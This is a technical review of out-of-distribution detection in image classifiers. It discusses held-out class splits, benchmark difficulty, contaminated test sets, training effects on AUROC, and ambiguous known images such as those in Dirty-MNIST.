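### Ten classes, held out one at a time

Ahmed and Courville recommend holding out each class in turn and training a classifier on the rest. They advise against a single fixed split because it may happen to suit one method. For example, race cars usually appear on race tracks, so a method that responds to backgrounds would look good if race cars were held out.

The CIFAR-10 experiments used a Wide ResNet with 28 convolutional layers, trained three times for each held-out class, for 30 networks in total. The score was the maximum softmax probability, which usually gives results close to those of entropy. With one class held out, chance is 10%. A second round repeated everything with networks that were also trained to predict how far an image had been rotated.

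| Held-out class | Accuracy on the nine known classes (%) | Average precision (%) | Average precision with rotation task (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deer | 95.9 | 49.1 | 50.4 |
| Bird | 95.9 | 46.6 | 51.5 |
| Airplane | 96.0 | 43.3 | 46.9 |
| Frog | 95.7 | 40.9 | 52.4 |
| Cat | 97.1 | 38.1 | 53.1 |
| Horse | 95.6 | 36.2 | 39.9 |
| Ship | 95.7 | 28.4 | 29.4 |
| Truck | 96.0 | 27.2 | 29.2 |
| Dog | 96.6 | 25.4 | 32.1 |
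| Automobile | 95.8 | 14.1 | 17.4 |

The second column gives the accuracies of the ordinary networks. They hardly vary, so a reader could not tell from them that detection of automobiles is close to random.

The likely reason is that truck remains a known class. The other known classes are airplane, ship and six animals, so wheels, windows and a road are enough to identify a truck. Images of cars have these features too, so the network probably labels most cars as trucks with high confidence. If trucks were also held out, no known class would resemble cars as closely, and cars would probably be much easier to detect.

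Similarity can't be the whole explanation. Cars and trucks resemble each other equally, yet held-out trucks reach 27.2% when automobile is known. The scores for held-out cats and dogs also differ (38.1% and 25.4%), and deer score highest of all even though horse remains known. Perhaps truck images vary more than car images, so the network learns to accept a wider range of pictures as trucks, but Ahmed and Courville didn't test this.

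On STL-10, which has nearly the same ten classes, average precision ranged from 14.5% for cars to 29.1% for birds, so cars were again the hardest class to detect. Ahmed and Courville also built small groups of similar ImageNet classes, including one of six spiders, where chance is 16.7%. Average precision was 29.2% with the black widow held out, but 13.0% with *Argiope aurantia* held out. That is below chance, so the networks tended to be more confident about this unseen spider than about the five they had trained on.

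### One split out of 252

There are 252 ways to choose five known classes from ten, and the five-and-five split of 2017 is one of them. Each half contains three animals and two vehicles, but the split separates automobile from truck, cat from dog, and deer from horse. Three of the five held-out classes are therefore closely related to a known class.

Of the 252 splits, 48 separate all three of these pairs, and 24 keep all three together. If separating similar classes matters as much as the automobile result suggests, the usual split is harder than most. At the other extreme, six splits have only animals as known classes and hold out the four vehicles and one animal, so their AUROC is likely to differ from that of the usual split.

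The total of 252 correctly counts a split and its reverse separately, because they are different tests. Training on automobiles and testing on trucks gave nearly twice the average precision of the opposite arrangement. The uncertainty about which half Sensoy and colleagues trained on in 2018 therefore matters.

A researcher with only one split can still see how each held-out class affects the result without further training. When the held-out classes have equal numbers of test images, the AUROC is the average of five AUROCs, each comparing one held-out class with all the known images. An AUROC of 75% could come from five classes near 75%, or from four at 85% and one at 35%. The cumulative curve for the held-out group is likewise the average of five class curves, and drawing them separately would reveal a class like automobile.

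### Easy and hard unseen classes

Vaze and colleagues controlled the difficulty in their Semantic Shift Benchmark. Its ImageNet part keeps the usual 1,000 classes as known and draws the unseen ones from a larger version of the database. For each candidate class, they added up the distances to all 1,000 known classes, measuring each distance as the length of the path between the two classes in ImageNet's hierarchy. They then selected 1,000 hard classes with small totals and 1,000 easy ones with large totals.

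For birds, Vaze and colleagues used CUB, a dataset of 200 species with labels for 312 visual attributes, such as a hooked bill or a yellow breast. Each species has a list of 312 numbers giving how often each attribute occurs in its images. The similarity of two species is the cosine of the angle between their lists, and an unseen species counts as hard if it is very similar to at least one known species. They drew a million random sets of 100 known species and kept the set that left the hardest unseen ones, so the split is deliberately harder than a typical one.

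The rule for aircraft is simpler. An unseen aircraft model counts as easy if its manufacturer is absent from the training data, and as hard if it shares a manufacturer, and sometimes a model family, with a known aircraft.

The table gives the AUROC for two methods, the maximum logit of an ordinary classifier and a specialised open-set method called ARPL+.

| Dataset | Maximum logit, easy (%) | Maximum logit, hard (%) | ARPL+, easy (%) | ARPL+, hard (%) |
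|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78.7 | 72.8 | 79.3 | 74.0 |
| CUB birds | 88.3 | 79.3 | 83.5 | 75.5 |
| Aircraft | 90.7 | 82.3 | 87.0 | 77.7 |

Scores fall by five to nine points from easy to hard classes, while the two methods never differ by more than five points on the same classes. If a paper tested one method on easy birds and another on hard birds, the difference in their scores would come mostly from the choice of birds.

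The number of unseen classes matters far less. Vaze and colleagues tested the ImageNet classifiers on 1,000 randomly chosen unseen classes and then on 10,000, and the AUROC fell by only about 0.6 points. Open-set researchers have traditionally described difficulty by "openness", which depends only on the numbers of classes. The openness values in *SpHOR* (Bahavan, Seneviratne and Halgamuge, 2025) equal one minus the square root of the known classes' share of all classes in the test. All 252 splits therefore have an openness of 29.3%.

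The two definitions of difficulty can disagree. An unseen class that is close to one known class but far from the other 999 has a large total distance, so it would tend to count as easy under the ImageNet rule. The rule for birds is based on the nearest known class, which fits the automobile result better. This difference may be one reason the gap between easy and hard is smaller on ImageNet, although the datasets differ in many other ways.

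Newer methods score higher, but the gap between easy and hard classes remains. Bahavan and colleagues tested SpHOR, which trains a network to place different classes in perpendicular directions of its feature space. Starting from a network pretrained on ImageNet, SpHOR reached 91.7% on the easy birds and 83.3% on the hard ones. Vaze and colleagues had avoided such pretraining because ImageNet shares classes with the bird dataset. Starting from random weights, SpHOR reached 87.5% on the easy birds and 77.5% on the hard ones.

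### Distinctions that training never required

In *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space*, Long, Zhang and colleagues argue that a network learns only certain distinctions from the known classes and cannot detect an unseen class that differs in other ways.

Long and colleagues begin with a linear classifier and assume that the inputs of each known class form a round Gaussian cloud with its own centre. The semantic difference space contains every direction formed by combining the differences between these centres. For K known classes it has at most K − 1 dimensions, so at most four when K = 5. Under mild assumptions about training, they prove that the classifier's weights are zero in every direction perpendicular to this space. If two classes have centres that differ only in perpendicular directions, the classifier's outputs have the same distribution for both,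 and no score computed from those outputs can separate them.

Suppose there are two known classes of equal size, with centres at (2, 0) and (−2, 0). They differ only in the first coordinate, so a trained classifier ignores the second. An unseen class centred at (2, 5) then gets exactly the same predictions as the first known class, despite its distance from that class. An input at (0, 0), halfway between the known centres, gets a prediction of 50% for each known class.

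An unseen class centred at (6, 0) differs from the known classes along the first coordinate, but it lies beyond the first known class, so the classifier is even more confident about it than about familiar inputs. A difference inside the space is necessary for detection, but this example shows that it doesn't guarantee high entropy.

Deep networks are not linear, and extending the proof to them requires strong assumptions, such as independent inputs. Long and colleagues call this part conceptual, so the experiments matter more. In one experiment, they trained some networks from scratch with a separate label for each of 100 ImageNet dog breeds. They trained others from scratch with a single label for all these dogs and 99 labels for non-dog classes. They then tested both kinds of network only on dogs, from the 100 familiar breeds and 26 new ones.

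When each breed had its own label, the maximum softmax probability had an AUROC of 74.0%. When the breeds were merged into a single dog label, its AUROC was 51.4%, and none of the 15 methods that Long and colleagues tried got above 53.0%. It seems unfair to call this a failure, since a network trained with the merged label is right to call a new breed a dog. Vaze and colleagues make the same point with a classifier trained on Labradors and British Shorthair cats. A poodle belongs to an unseen class if the labels stand for breeds, but to a familiar one if they stand for dogs and cats, and the two training classes don't show which meaning is intended.

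A second experiment avoids this objection. Each image in DomainNet has one label for its object and another for its style, such as painting or clip art. Long and colleagues used the same images to train some networks to recognise 300 objects and others to recognise five styles. On 50 new objects in the same five styles, the AUROC of the maximum softmax probability was 75.1% for the object networks and 51.4% for the style networks. Only the training labels differed, so this is good evidence that the distinctions a network learns limit which unfamiliar inputs it can detect.

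The limit is harder to predict. Training on objects does not require a network to tell styles apart, yet the object networks detected a new style, quick line drawings, with an AUROC of 80.4%. For clip art, the AUROC was 53.0%. Long and colleagues explain that line drawings also differ in the features that identify objects. This is plausible because accuracy fell to 14.5% on line drawings and only to 61.7% on clip art, but the explanation came after the results. Nobody can yet derive a deep network's feature space from its list of labels, so a researcher could be tempted to call a class undetectable merely because the usual scores failed to detect it.

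As a partial check, Long and colleagues trained a small linear classifier on a network's internal features to separate known from unseen images. On the hard ImageNet classes of the Semantic Shift Benchmark, it reached an AUROC of 96.8%, while the best of ten detection methods reached 77.2%. The linear classifier had an advantage because it learned from examples of the unseen classes and could use any photographic difference between the two sets. Still, a low score like the one for automobiles doesn't prove that a network's features fail to separate cars from trucks, because the features may hold information that doesn't affect the output probabilities.

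### When the unseen images show known objects

An image labelled as unseen may contain an object from a known class, or something that reasonable people would call by the name of a known class. Ahmed and Courville point out that TinyImageNet, a popular source of unseen images for CIFAR-10 classifiers, includes dogs, cats, frogs and birds.

The damage is easy to estimate. Suppose a share c of the supposedly unseen images really belongs to known classes and gets the same scores as other known images. For these images the AUROC is 50%, so the measured AUROC is

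(1 − c) × (true AUROC) + c × 50%.

With c = 10%, a true AUROC of 90% becomes 86%. The acceptance rate at a threshold that accepts 95% of known images changes more. If the detector accepts 20% of the truly unseen images at that threshold, the measured rate is 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 95%, or 27.5%. As the detector improves, a larger share of its apparent errors are correct decisions.

Audits have found images of known objects in the out-of-distribution test sets used with ImageNet classifiers. *In or Out?* (2023) concludes that, with those images removed, many detectors work better than earlier results suggested. It introduced a cleaned test set, NINCO, which has 5,879 images from 64 classes, according to *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025). A later set, ImageNet-OOD, has 31,807 images from 637 classes. People inspected every image in both sets.

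Even careful inspection leaves doubtful cases. Rozumnyi and colleagues found their 655 images of unseen objects by checking 2,597 ImageNet validation images to which earlier annotators had assigned no class. Two people judged each image independently, using image search and a language model, and a third helped resolve disagreements. They found a known object in 962 images, and could not agree on a label or lacked enough evidence for one in another 980. The earlier annotators had marked 474 of the images as definitely outside ImageNet's classes, but 197 of these (42%) showed a known object.

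Classes can also overlap when their names differ. In *Toward a Realistic Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Recalcati, Garcea and colleagues (2024) studied a Places365 scene classifier, with unseen images drawn from ImageNet. Most users would be satisfied if the classifier labeled a picture of a bed "bedroom" or a picture of an alp "mountain", but the usual test counts both as errors. Comparing class names misses these overlaps, and can miss even identical classes when one dataset writes an underscore where the other has a space.

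Recalcati and colleagues tried several rules for deciding which ImageNet classes to treat as known. When they removed only the 32 classes that the datasets had in common, the maximum softmax probability had an AUROC of 64.4%. When they used similarity of meaning and treated 140 classes as known, the AUROC fell to 62.3%. It was 69.6% in a version with hand-assigned labels, which counted 356 ImageNet classes as known and added images from a third dataset. A separate detector trained on the network's features had the highest AUROC under the automatic rules, but simple scores from the logits overtook it on the hand-labelled version. The researchers warn that some hand-assigned labels may reward the classifier's own mistakes.

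Splitting CIFAR-10 by class mostly avoids these problems, because its ten labels don't overlap. Splits of larger datasets need checking. For example, Ahmed and Courville dropped a group of ImageNet beetles after noticing that the labels "leaf beetle" and "ladybug" sometimes applied to the same picture.

### Several splits and several seeds

The remedy is to test on several random splits, recorded before any training. CIFAR-10 has only ten possible splits with one held-out class, so all of them can be run. With five held-out classes, it is convenient to draw five random splits and use each twice, swapping the training and held-out classes the second time. This gives ten tests, and each class is held out in exactly five of them.

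Each split also needs more than one random seed, because otherwise the experimenter can't tell whether two splits differ or whether training was simply luckier on one of them. Call the standard deviation between splits σ_split and the standard deviation between seeds within a split σ_seed. For S randomly chosen splits with R seeds each, the standard error of the overall average is approximately

√( σ_split²/S + σ_seed²/(SR) ).

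The table shows what this means for someone who can afford 20 networks, if σ_split is 3 points and σ_seed is 1 point.

| Splits | Seeds per split | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 2 | 1.0 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.7 |

Additional seeds on a single split barely improve the precision of the average. Twenty splits with one seed each give the most precise average but no estimate of σ_seed, so ten splits with two seeds each is a sensible compromise.

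In Ahmed and Courville's results, the imbalance is greater than in this example. Average precision has a standard deviation of 11.0 points between the ten held-out classes and about 1.0 between runs with the same held-out class. They report an overall average of 34.9% with a standard deviation of 0.4, which correctly describes only how much that average varied over three repetitions. A reader could easily mistake the 0.4 for the uncertainty about a new unseen class, which is more than twenty times as large.

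A comparison between two methods should use the same splits for both and measure the difference within each split. The rotation task raised the average precision from 34.9% to 40.2%, a gain of 5.3 points. The ten differences, one for each held-out class, are all positive, and their mean has a standard error of only 1.5 points. Treating the two columns as separate samples of ten classes would give a standard error of about 5.3 points, as large as the gain itself. These standard errors are rough because the networks aren't independent (any two share eight known classes), but there is little doubt that the rotation task improved the average precision.

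The size of the gain from the rotation task depended on the held-out class. It was 15.1 points with cats held out and 1.0 with ships, so two groups of researchers who each tested only one class could honestly have reached opposite conclusions about whether the task is worth using.

Published results rarely let readers separate the spread between splits from the spread between seeds. Vaze and colleagues followed the open-set custom of averaging over five splits, and with six known CIFAR-10 classes, the AUROC of their four methods had a standard deviation between splits of 1.3 to 1.8 points. They trained their improved baselines with the same random seed, 0, on every split, and one seed per split isn't enough to tell how much of such a spread is training noise. Bahavan and colleagues used three seeds on one fixed split per dataset in the Semantic Shift Benchmark. A full report would give the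 average, the standard deviations between splits and between seeds, and the score for every split, so that readers can look up the kind of unseen class they care about.

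## How accuracy, training and pretraining move the curves

Two methods can have different curves on the same class split simply because one set of networks was trained better. In the 2017 comparison on CIFAR-10, error rates on the known classes ranged from 16% to 24%. The curves for the held-out classes therefore reflect differences in how well the networks had learned the known classes as well as in how they represented uncertainty.

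### Accurate classifiers tend to detect better

Vaze and colleagues trained a small convolutional network with three open-set methods on class splits of several small datasets, from MNIST digits to TinyImageNet. The correlation between closed-set accuracy and the AUROC for detecting unseen classes was 0.95.

Part of this correlation probably comes from the mix of datasets. Digits are easy to classify and unseen digits are easy to detect, while both tasks are hard on TinyImageNet, so the correlation could be high even if accuracy made no difference within any one dataset. Vaze and colleagues provide a cleaner test with a series of networks trained only on TinyImageNet, with 20 known and 180 unseen classes. They used the largest logit as the score, and each row below keeps the changes from the rows above it. An epoch is one pass through the training images.

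| Training | Accuracy (%) | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 epochs, random crops | 64.3 | 69.6 |
| 200 epochs, smoother learning-rate schedule | 77.7 | 74.8 |
| Stronger random distortions of the images | 79.8 | 76.6 |
| 600 epochs | 82.5 | 78.2 |
| Gradual warm-up of the learning rate | 82.5 | 78.4 |
| Label smoothing | 84.2 | 83.0 |
| Ensemble of five | 85.3 | 84.0 |

The correlation was still 0.93, but accuracy and AUROC did not rise in proportion. The first change added 13.4 points of accuracy and 5.2 points of AUROC. Label smoothing, which trains the network to predict less extreme probabilities, added only 1.7 points of accuracy but 4.6 of AUROC, so it must have helped detection in some way other than through accuracy.

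On CIFAR-10, with six known classes and four unseen ones, better training raised the AUROC of the maximum softmax probability from 67.7% to 90.1%. Using the largest logit as the score gave 93.6%. The improved training ran longer and used stronger distortions and a better learning-rate schedule. It used no label smoothing, because the best smoothing value on validation images was zero. Vaze and colleagues trained for 600 epochs, whereas the networks behind the old 67.7% figure had trained for only 30, according to the published code.

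An undertrained baseline can make a new method look better than it is. OSRCI, a 2018 method that generates artificial images to stand in for unseen classes, had a published AUROC of 69.9% on CIFAR-10, 2.2 points above the baseline. When Vaze and colleagues retrained both with the improved recipe, OSRCI reached 87.2% but was 2.9 points below the baseline.

The link is weaker on ImageNet across networks of very different designs, with a correlation of 0.88 for hard unseen classes and 0.63 for easy ones. Among the ResNets alone, which share a family of designs, the correlation was at least 0.99 for both.

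### Why accuracy might help

Vaze and colleagues explain the link through calibration. A classifier is calibrated if its top probability matches how often it is right, so a top probability of 0.8 means it is right 80% of the time. With unlimited data, the usual training loss is lowest for a calibrated classifier. If more accurate networks come closer to that minimum, their confidence should be better calibrated, and a low top probability should be a more reliable sign of an unfamiliar image.

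The last step is weak because calibration concerns only the known classes. A network that gives its top class a probability of 0.84 on every image and is right 84% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't separate trucks from cats. Similarly, in *Variational Inference of overparameterized Bayesian Neural Networks*, the calibration error was low both for networks that were accurate and confident and for networks that were neither.

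*One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) provides another check, using 56 ResNet-50 networks that others had trained on ImageNet with different recipes, some of which included adversarial training. As the adversarial changes grew from zero to a mild level, the calibration error fell from 3.5% to 1.8%, but the AUROC fell from 88.9% to 87.9%. With much larger changes, calibration, accuracy and detection all got worse. Calibration therefore seems a poor guide to small differences in detection, though a one-point drop in AUROC is too small to refute the explanation.

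Vaze and colleagues also offer an explanation based on the feature vector, the list of numbers that the last layer receives for each image. During training on CIFAR-10, the average length (norm) of this vector grew much more for known classes than for unseen ones. Longer vectors reduce the loss on images that the network classifies correctly, but the loss penalizes them on images that are hard to classify. If images of unseen classes resemble these hard images, they should get shorter vectors.

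Shorter feature vectors can also raise entropy. In the version of the network that Vaze and colleagues analysed, each logit is the dot product of the feature vector and a weight vector, with no bias term. Halving the feature vector's length without changing its direction therefore halves every logit. This is equivalent to doubling the softmax temperature for that image, which never lowers entropy. The softmax still discards some information about length, which may be why the largest logit did better than the maximum probability.

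There is also a purely arithmetical reason for the link. If a is the accuracy on the known test images, then

AUROC = a × (AUROC against correctly classified images) + (1 − a) × (AUROC against misclassified images).

Krumpl and colleagues report both parts for the maximum softmax probability. Averaged over their networks and test sets, the AUROC was 90.7% when they compared unseen images with correctly classified known images, but only 67.7% with misclassified ones. If these values stayed fixed, raising accuracy from 70% to 80% would raise the AUROC from 83.8% to 86.1%, even with no change in how the network treats unseen classes. At the same rate, the eight-point accuracy gap between dropout and weight decay in 2017 would change the AUROC by about 1.8 points. This effect is far too small to explain the 22-point gain on CIFAR-10, but many published differences between methods are only one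 or two points.

### Accuracy gains that don't help detection

Ahmed and Courville tested whether any gain in accuracy is enough to improve out-of-distribution detection. While training on CIFAR-10 with one class held out, they covered a random square of 16 by 16 pixels near the centre of each image. This raised the average accuracy from 96.03% to 96.27%, but average precision fell from 34.9% to 34.4%.

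The 0.5-point drop is too small to show that masking harms detection. Each figure comes from three repetitions, with standard deviations of 0.41 and 0.74 points, so the drop is about one standard error. The lack of improvement is more informative. Their rotation task raised accuracy by 0.80 points and average precision by 5.3. At that rate, the 0.24-point accuracy gain from masking should have raised average precision by about 1.6 points. The actual result is about four standard errors below that, which is fairly good evidence that the two changes affected the network differently, even though the standard error is uncertain with only three repetitions.

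Ahmed and Courville suggest that a network can become more accurate without learning much about what defines a class. If only one of the known animals has fur, the network can recognise it by the texture of its fur and ignore its shape. It will then confidently mislabel any other furry animal.

Among the 56 networks studied by Krumpl and colleagues, more accurate networks tended to have a higher AUROC, but only up to 76.19% accuracy, the level of the original ResNet-50 recipe. The rank correlation was 0.38 up to that level and −0.08 above it. Krumpl and colleagues describe this as a rise followed by a fall, but "a rise followed by a plateau" seems safer, because a correlation of −0.08 among at most 56 networks would be indistinguishable from zero. They report a very small p-value, presumably because they count each network once for every combination of detector and test set.

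Some training recipes clearly hurt particular detectors. MixUp and CutMix, which blend two training images and their labels, narrowed the range of the largest logits and increased their overlap between known and unseen images. The decline at high accuracy was large for two detectors that adjust the network's internal activations, and negligible for GEN, a score based on a generalised form of entropy. An entropy-based test may therefore be less sensitive to these recipes than some newer detectors are, though GEN isn't identical to predictive entropy.

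Most of the accuracies in Vaze and colleagues' TinyImageNet series come from when the network still had a lot to learn about the known classes. The two studies are compatible if better training reliably improves detection only up to a point.

### Single settings that shift entropy

Some settings move the entropy curves directly, whatever the method.

**Label smoothing** takes part of the correct class's target of 1 and spreads it evenly over all classes. With five known classes and a smoothing value of 0.1, the targets are 0.92 for the correct class and 0.02 for each of the others. A network that matches them exactly has an entropy of 0.39 on every training image, compared with zero for ordinary targets. For TinyImageNet, Vaze and colleagues chose a smoothing value of 0.9. In the standard form of label smoothing with 20 classes, this gives the correct class a target of only 0.145, and the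 entropy of the targets is 98% of the maximum. A cumulative curve for the unseen classes alone would look almost perfect for such a network, but this would not show that it can detect them, because its entropy on known classes would be high too. The network did detect unseen classes fairly well, with an AUROC of 82.7% for the maximum probability.

**The dropout rate** controls how much the sampled predictions differ. A unit that stays on with probability π has a variance of π(1 − π), which is largest at π = 0.5. Louizos and Welling conclude that tuning the rate away from 0.5 will always make the predictions more confident. In a small regression experiment, a dropout network that learned its own rate had the least convincing uncertainty of the methods they compared.

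Their conclusion is doubtful for rates above 0.5. Networks usually scale up the remaining units to compensate for the missing ones, so the relevant quantity is the variance divided by the squared mean, (1 − π)/π. This is 0.11 when a tenth of the units are off, 1 when half are off and 4 when 80% are off. A higher rate can therefore add more noise, although training may adapt the weights to reduce its effect. Either way, a comparison with dropout applies only to the rate used.

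**The weight of the prior** affects the curves of Bayesian networks trained with variational inference. Their training objective has one term for fitting the labels and another for keeping the distribution of the network's weights close to the prior. Researchers often multiply the second term by a number below 1. Raising this number raises entropy on both known and unseen images, as the earlier histograms for CIFAR-10 and house numbers showed. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 also fell in those experiments, though at first more slowly than confidence.

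*Variational Inference of overparameterized Bayesian Neural Networks* also proves that, for networks with one hidden layer, leaving the number at 1 makes the fitted distribution collapse to the prior as the layer widens. The paper recommends a value proportional to the number of training images divided by the number of neurons. Two Bayesian networks of different widths can therefore have very different entropies at the same setting. Removing half of the CIFAR-10 classes halves the number of images in the fitting term, so a value carried over from a ten-class experiment doubles the prior's relative influence.

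A higher softmax temperature also raises entropy on both groups, and it doesn't even require retraining.

The ranking of methods can change from one network to another, as you would expect with so many settings involved. For example, ensembles beat dropout in the fully connected networks of 2016 but not in the LeNet of 2017.

### Backbones that have already seen the held-out classes

Many classifiers start from a backbone, a network already trained on a larger collection of images. The experimenter adds a new last layer and trains it on the known classes, often adjusting the backbone as well. If the larger collection included trucks, the backbone may already have features that distinguish trucks from cars, even though trucks were held out when the last layer was trained. A good result is then weak evidence of how well the classifier would handle classes that were absent from all of its training.

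In Vaze and colleagues' ImageNet comparison, a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, detected unseen classes better than its accuracy would suggest. It had first trained on ImageNet-21K, the larger database from which the unseen classes came, and then on the 1,000 known classes. Exposure to the unseen classes during pretraining may not fully explain the result, since another network in the comparison, MLP-Mixer, had the same pretraining and they don't mention it as an exception.

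For birds, cars and aircraft, ImageNet pretraining would have caused the same problem, so they started from a network trained without labels on Places, a collection of scene images. Some of those images may well include a bird or a car, but the network was never trained to identify species or models.

SpHOR gains four to six points on the bird dataset from ImageNet pretraining. Some of this gain may come from familiarity with the held-out species and some from better features in general, and the comparison can't separate the two. Pretraining one backbone on all of ImageNet and another on ImageNet without the held-out classes could separate them, although this would take a lot of compute.

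Held-out classes that appear in the pretraining data can still make a useful test. A deployed model with a pretrained backbone will often receive inputs from classes that are missing from the known labels but present in the pretraining data, and the test measures performance on such inputs. It doesn't show how well the model detects classes that are new to the backbone.

Krumpl and colleagues used only networks trained on ImageNet itself, so that pretraining couldn't expose them to the unseen classes. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compared convolutional networks trained from scratch with vision transformers fine-tuned from pretrained weights. For the convolutional networks, scores based on logits did best on unseen images close to the known ones, and scores based on distances in feature space became more competitive as the images grew less similar. For the transformers, the best scores often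 measured how badly a simplified description of the training features fitted a new image. The two groups differ in both design and pretraining, so this comparison doesn't show which difference matters more. Differences in accuracy are unlikely to explain the detector rankings as a whole, because the rankings were still associated with the geometry of the features after controlling for performance on the known classes.

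A strong network can also lose much of its lead when the unseen images come from the same source as the known ones. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested EVA02-L-448, a large pretrained vision transformer, at a threshold that accepts 95% of known images. It accepted an average of 21.2% of the unseen images in older test sets, the lowest rate of the eight classifiers they compared, but 65.0% of the unseen images they collected from ImageNet's validation set. All eight classifiers did worst on these new images.

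### Making the comparison fairer

The first step is to train every method with the same network design, number of epochs and image distortions, and to spend the same effort tuning each one with known classes. This would have prevented OSRCI's misleading lead. A shared training recipe can still favour one method. In the results of Krumpl and colleagues, the pairing of network and detector accounted for 21% of the variance in AUROC, more than either did alone. Repeating the comparison with two or three recipes would show whether the ranking depends on the recipe.

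Accuracies should also be as close as possible, but stopping the better network early to match them would mean testing a network that nobody would use. It is usually better to report the accuracies and add a second AUROC that compares the held-out images with only the correctly classified known images, as Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier do. This removes the arithmetical advantage of misclassifying fewer images. The ordinary AUROC is still needed, because a deployed system can't filter out the images it misclassifies.

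Before drawing the curves, the experimenter should calibrate each method by fitting a temperature on validation images of the known classes. For an ensemble, this means tempering the averaged prediction. For the earlier network that gives its top class only 0.24 on every image but is right 84% of the time, calibration would lower the temperature to about 0.08, raising the top class to 0.84 and leaving 0.04 for each of the others. The entropy then drops from 1.605 to 0.66 on every image, and the apparent advantage disappears. Calibration can't make this network detect unfamiliar images, but it keeps general underconfidence from being mistaken for that ability.

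A paper should name the data used to pretrain any backbone and state whether they include the held-out classes. Comparing class names can reveal some overlap, but large datasets contain many objects that their labels don't mention. Training from scratch avoids this problem and takes little compute on CIFAR-10.

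## Known images with high entropy

Even a well-calibrated classifier should be uncertain about some images of known classes. If a blurred photograph is equally likely to show a cat or a deer, the right prediction is 50% for each, with an entropy of 0.693. An entropy threshold of 0.5 would flag this photograph as coming from an unseen class. The test would count this as a false alarm, even though the prediction was the best possible.

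Ordinary datasets contain images from known classes that have high entropy. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) reports an AUROC of 97% for separating MNIST digits from FashionMNIST clothing by entropy, but some digits had high entropy because they were hard to read or had wrong labels. In *Detecting Novelties with Empty Classes* (2023), a FashionMNIST classifier's predictions were uncertain for the known classes T-shirt, pullover and shirt. An entropy threshold of 0.1 was enough for MNIST, but the researchers raised it to 0.75 for FashionMNIST to avoid too many false alarms.

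### Dirty-MNIST

Kirsch, Mukhoti and colleagues (2021) argued in *On Pitfalls in OoD Detection* that predictive entropy is the wrong score for this task because ambiguous known images also have high entropy and so are mistaken for unseen ones. To demonstrate this, they created Dirty-MNIST, which adds ambiguous digits to MNIST. The same five researchers later used it to test a remedy in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2023).

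They made the ambiguous digits as follows.

1. A variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image to a short list of numbers and can turn such a list back into an image, compressed two different digits. Mixing the two lists and decoding the result gave an image somewhere between the digits, such as a 4 that could be a 9.
2. An ensemble of MNIST classifiers predicted the class probabilities of each new image. The researchers drew several labels at random from these probabilities, so the same image could appear in the training data as both a 4 and a 9.
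3. They discarded images on which the ensemble's mutual information was high, since these tended to be junk that resembled no digit.
4. From the rest they selected images with a wide range of entropies in every class.

This produced 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Dirty-MNIST combines them with equal numbers of ordinary digits.

The researchers then trained three new networks on Dirty-MNIST and used FashionMNIST as the unseen data. In the histograms, most ordinary digits had entropies near zero, and the ambiguous digits spread out to higher values, as they should. But the clothing images overlapped heavily with the ambiguous digits. Entropy therefore detected the clothing poorly, with an AUROC between 83.0% and 84.2% for all three networks, even though their probabilities were well calibrated on the digits, with errors of only about 2%.

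Suppose the AUROC is 97% for ordinary digits, as in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, and 84% for an equal mix of ordinary and ambiguous ones. The AUROC for the ambiguous digits alone must then be about 71%, though this is only an estimate because the two figures come from different networks. If 5% of the known images were ambiguous instead of 50%, the overall AUROC would be 95.7%, and few readers would notice a problem. But if a user set the threshold to allow 5% false alarms, most of those false alarms might still be ambiguous digits.

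The mix also affects comparisons between papers. *Uncertainty Estimation by Flexible Evidential Deep Learning* (2025) describes a Dirty-MNIST test set with 10,000 ordinary and 60,000 ambiguous digits. On the same assumptions, a network that scores 84% on the equal mix would score about 75% on this test set.

### Why the usual datasets hide the problem

Mukhoti and colleagues point out that if one type of uncertainty is low, predictive entropy is a good measure of the other. When nearly all known images are clear, high entropy usually means that an image is unfamiliar. *A Noisy Elephant in the Room* (2024) names MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet among the most popular training datasets in this field and describes all four as carefully curated and reliably labelled. Datasets collected for practical use tend to have more labelling errors, and some of their images are ambiguous even to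 experts.

A class split can also hide ambiguity. A classifier trained on all ten CIFAR-10 classes might assign a blurry image of a cat 50% probability for cat and 50% for dog. In the usual five-and-five split, cat is known and dog is held out, so the network has no output for dog and may put nearly all its probability on cat. The curve for known images then shows lower entropy than it would for the ten-class classifier. Splits that separate similar classes may therefore both make held-out images harder to detect and make known images seem less ambiguous.

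Mukhoti and colleagues also checked which scores ten papers on OOD detection used. Six used only the maximum softmax probability of a single network. Of the other four, three used the maximum probability of an averaged prediction, three used predictive entropy and two used mutual information, with some using more than one. None of the ten examined whether ambiguous known images affected its results. The list isn't exhaustive and was chosen by critics of entropy, so it can't show how common the omission was, but it includes some of the field's standard references.

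### Mutual information and feature density

One remedy is to score images by mutual information, which is close to zero for an ambiguous digit if all members of an ensemble give it the same divided prediction. An unfamiliar image should score higher if the members disagree about it.

Mukhoti and colleagues tested this idea with active learning, in which a model repeatedly selects images for people to label and then trains on them. An ambiguous image is a poor choice because the model learns little from its label. The pool held 1,000 ordinary and 60,000 ambiguous digits, and each model started with 20 labelled images and added five at a time. When a single network selected images by entropy, its accuracy peaked at about 50%. An ensemble that used mutual information did much better. On clean MNIST, the choice of measure mattered less. The ensemble reached 90% accuracy with 155 images when it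 used mutual information and with 185 when it used predictive entropy.

Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU) separates novelty from ambiguity using only one network. It measures novelty by feature density, which is high where an image's features resemble those of the training images, and it measures ambiguity by softmax entropy.

1. Train a classifier in the usual way, but with two constraints on its design, described below.
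2. Run all the training images through it once and record each image's feature vector.
3. For each class, fit a Gaussian distribution to the feature vectors, using the mean and covariance of that class.
4. For a new image with feature vector z, compute the density q(z) = Σ π_k N(z; μ_k, Σ_k), where π_k is the share of training images in class k, and μ_k and Σ_k are the mean and covariance.
5. If the density is low, treat the image as unfamiliar and ignore the softmax. If it is high, use the softmax entropy to decide whether the image is clear or ambiguous.

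The threshold can come from the training images alone, for example the density that 99% of them exceed.

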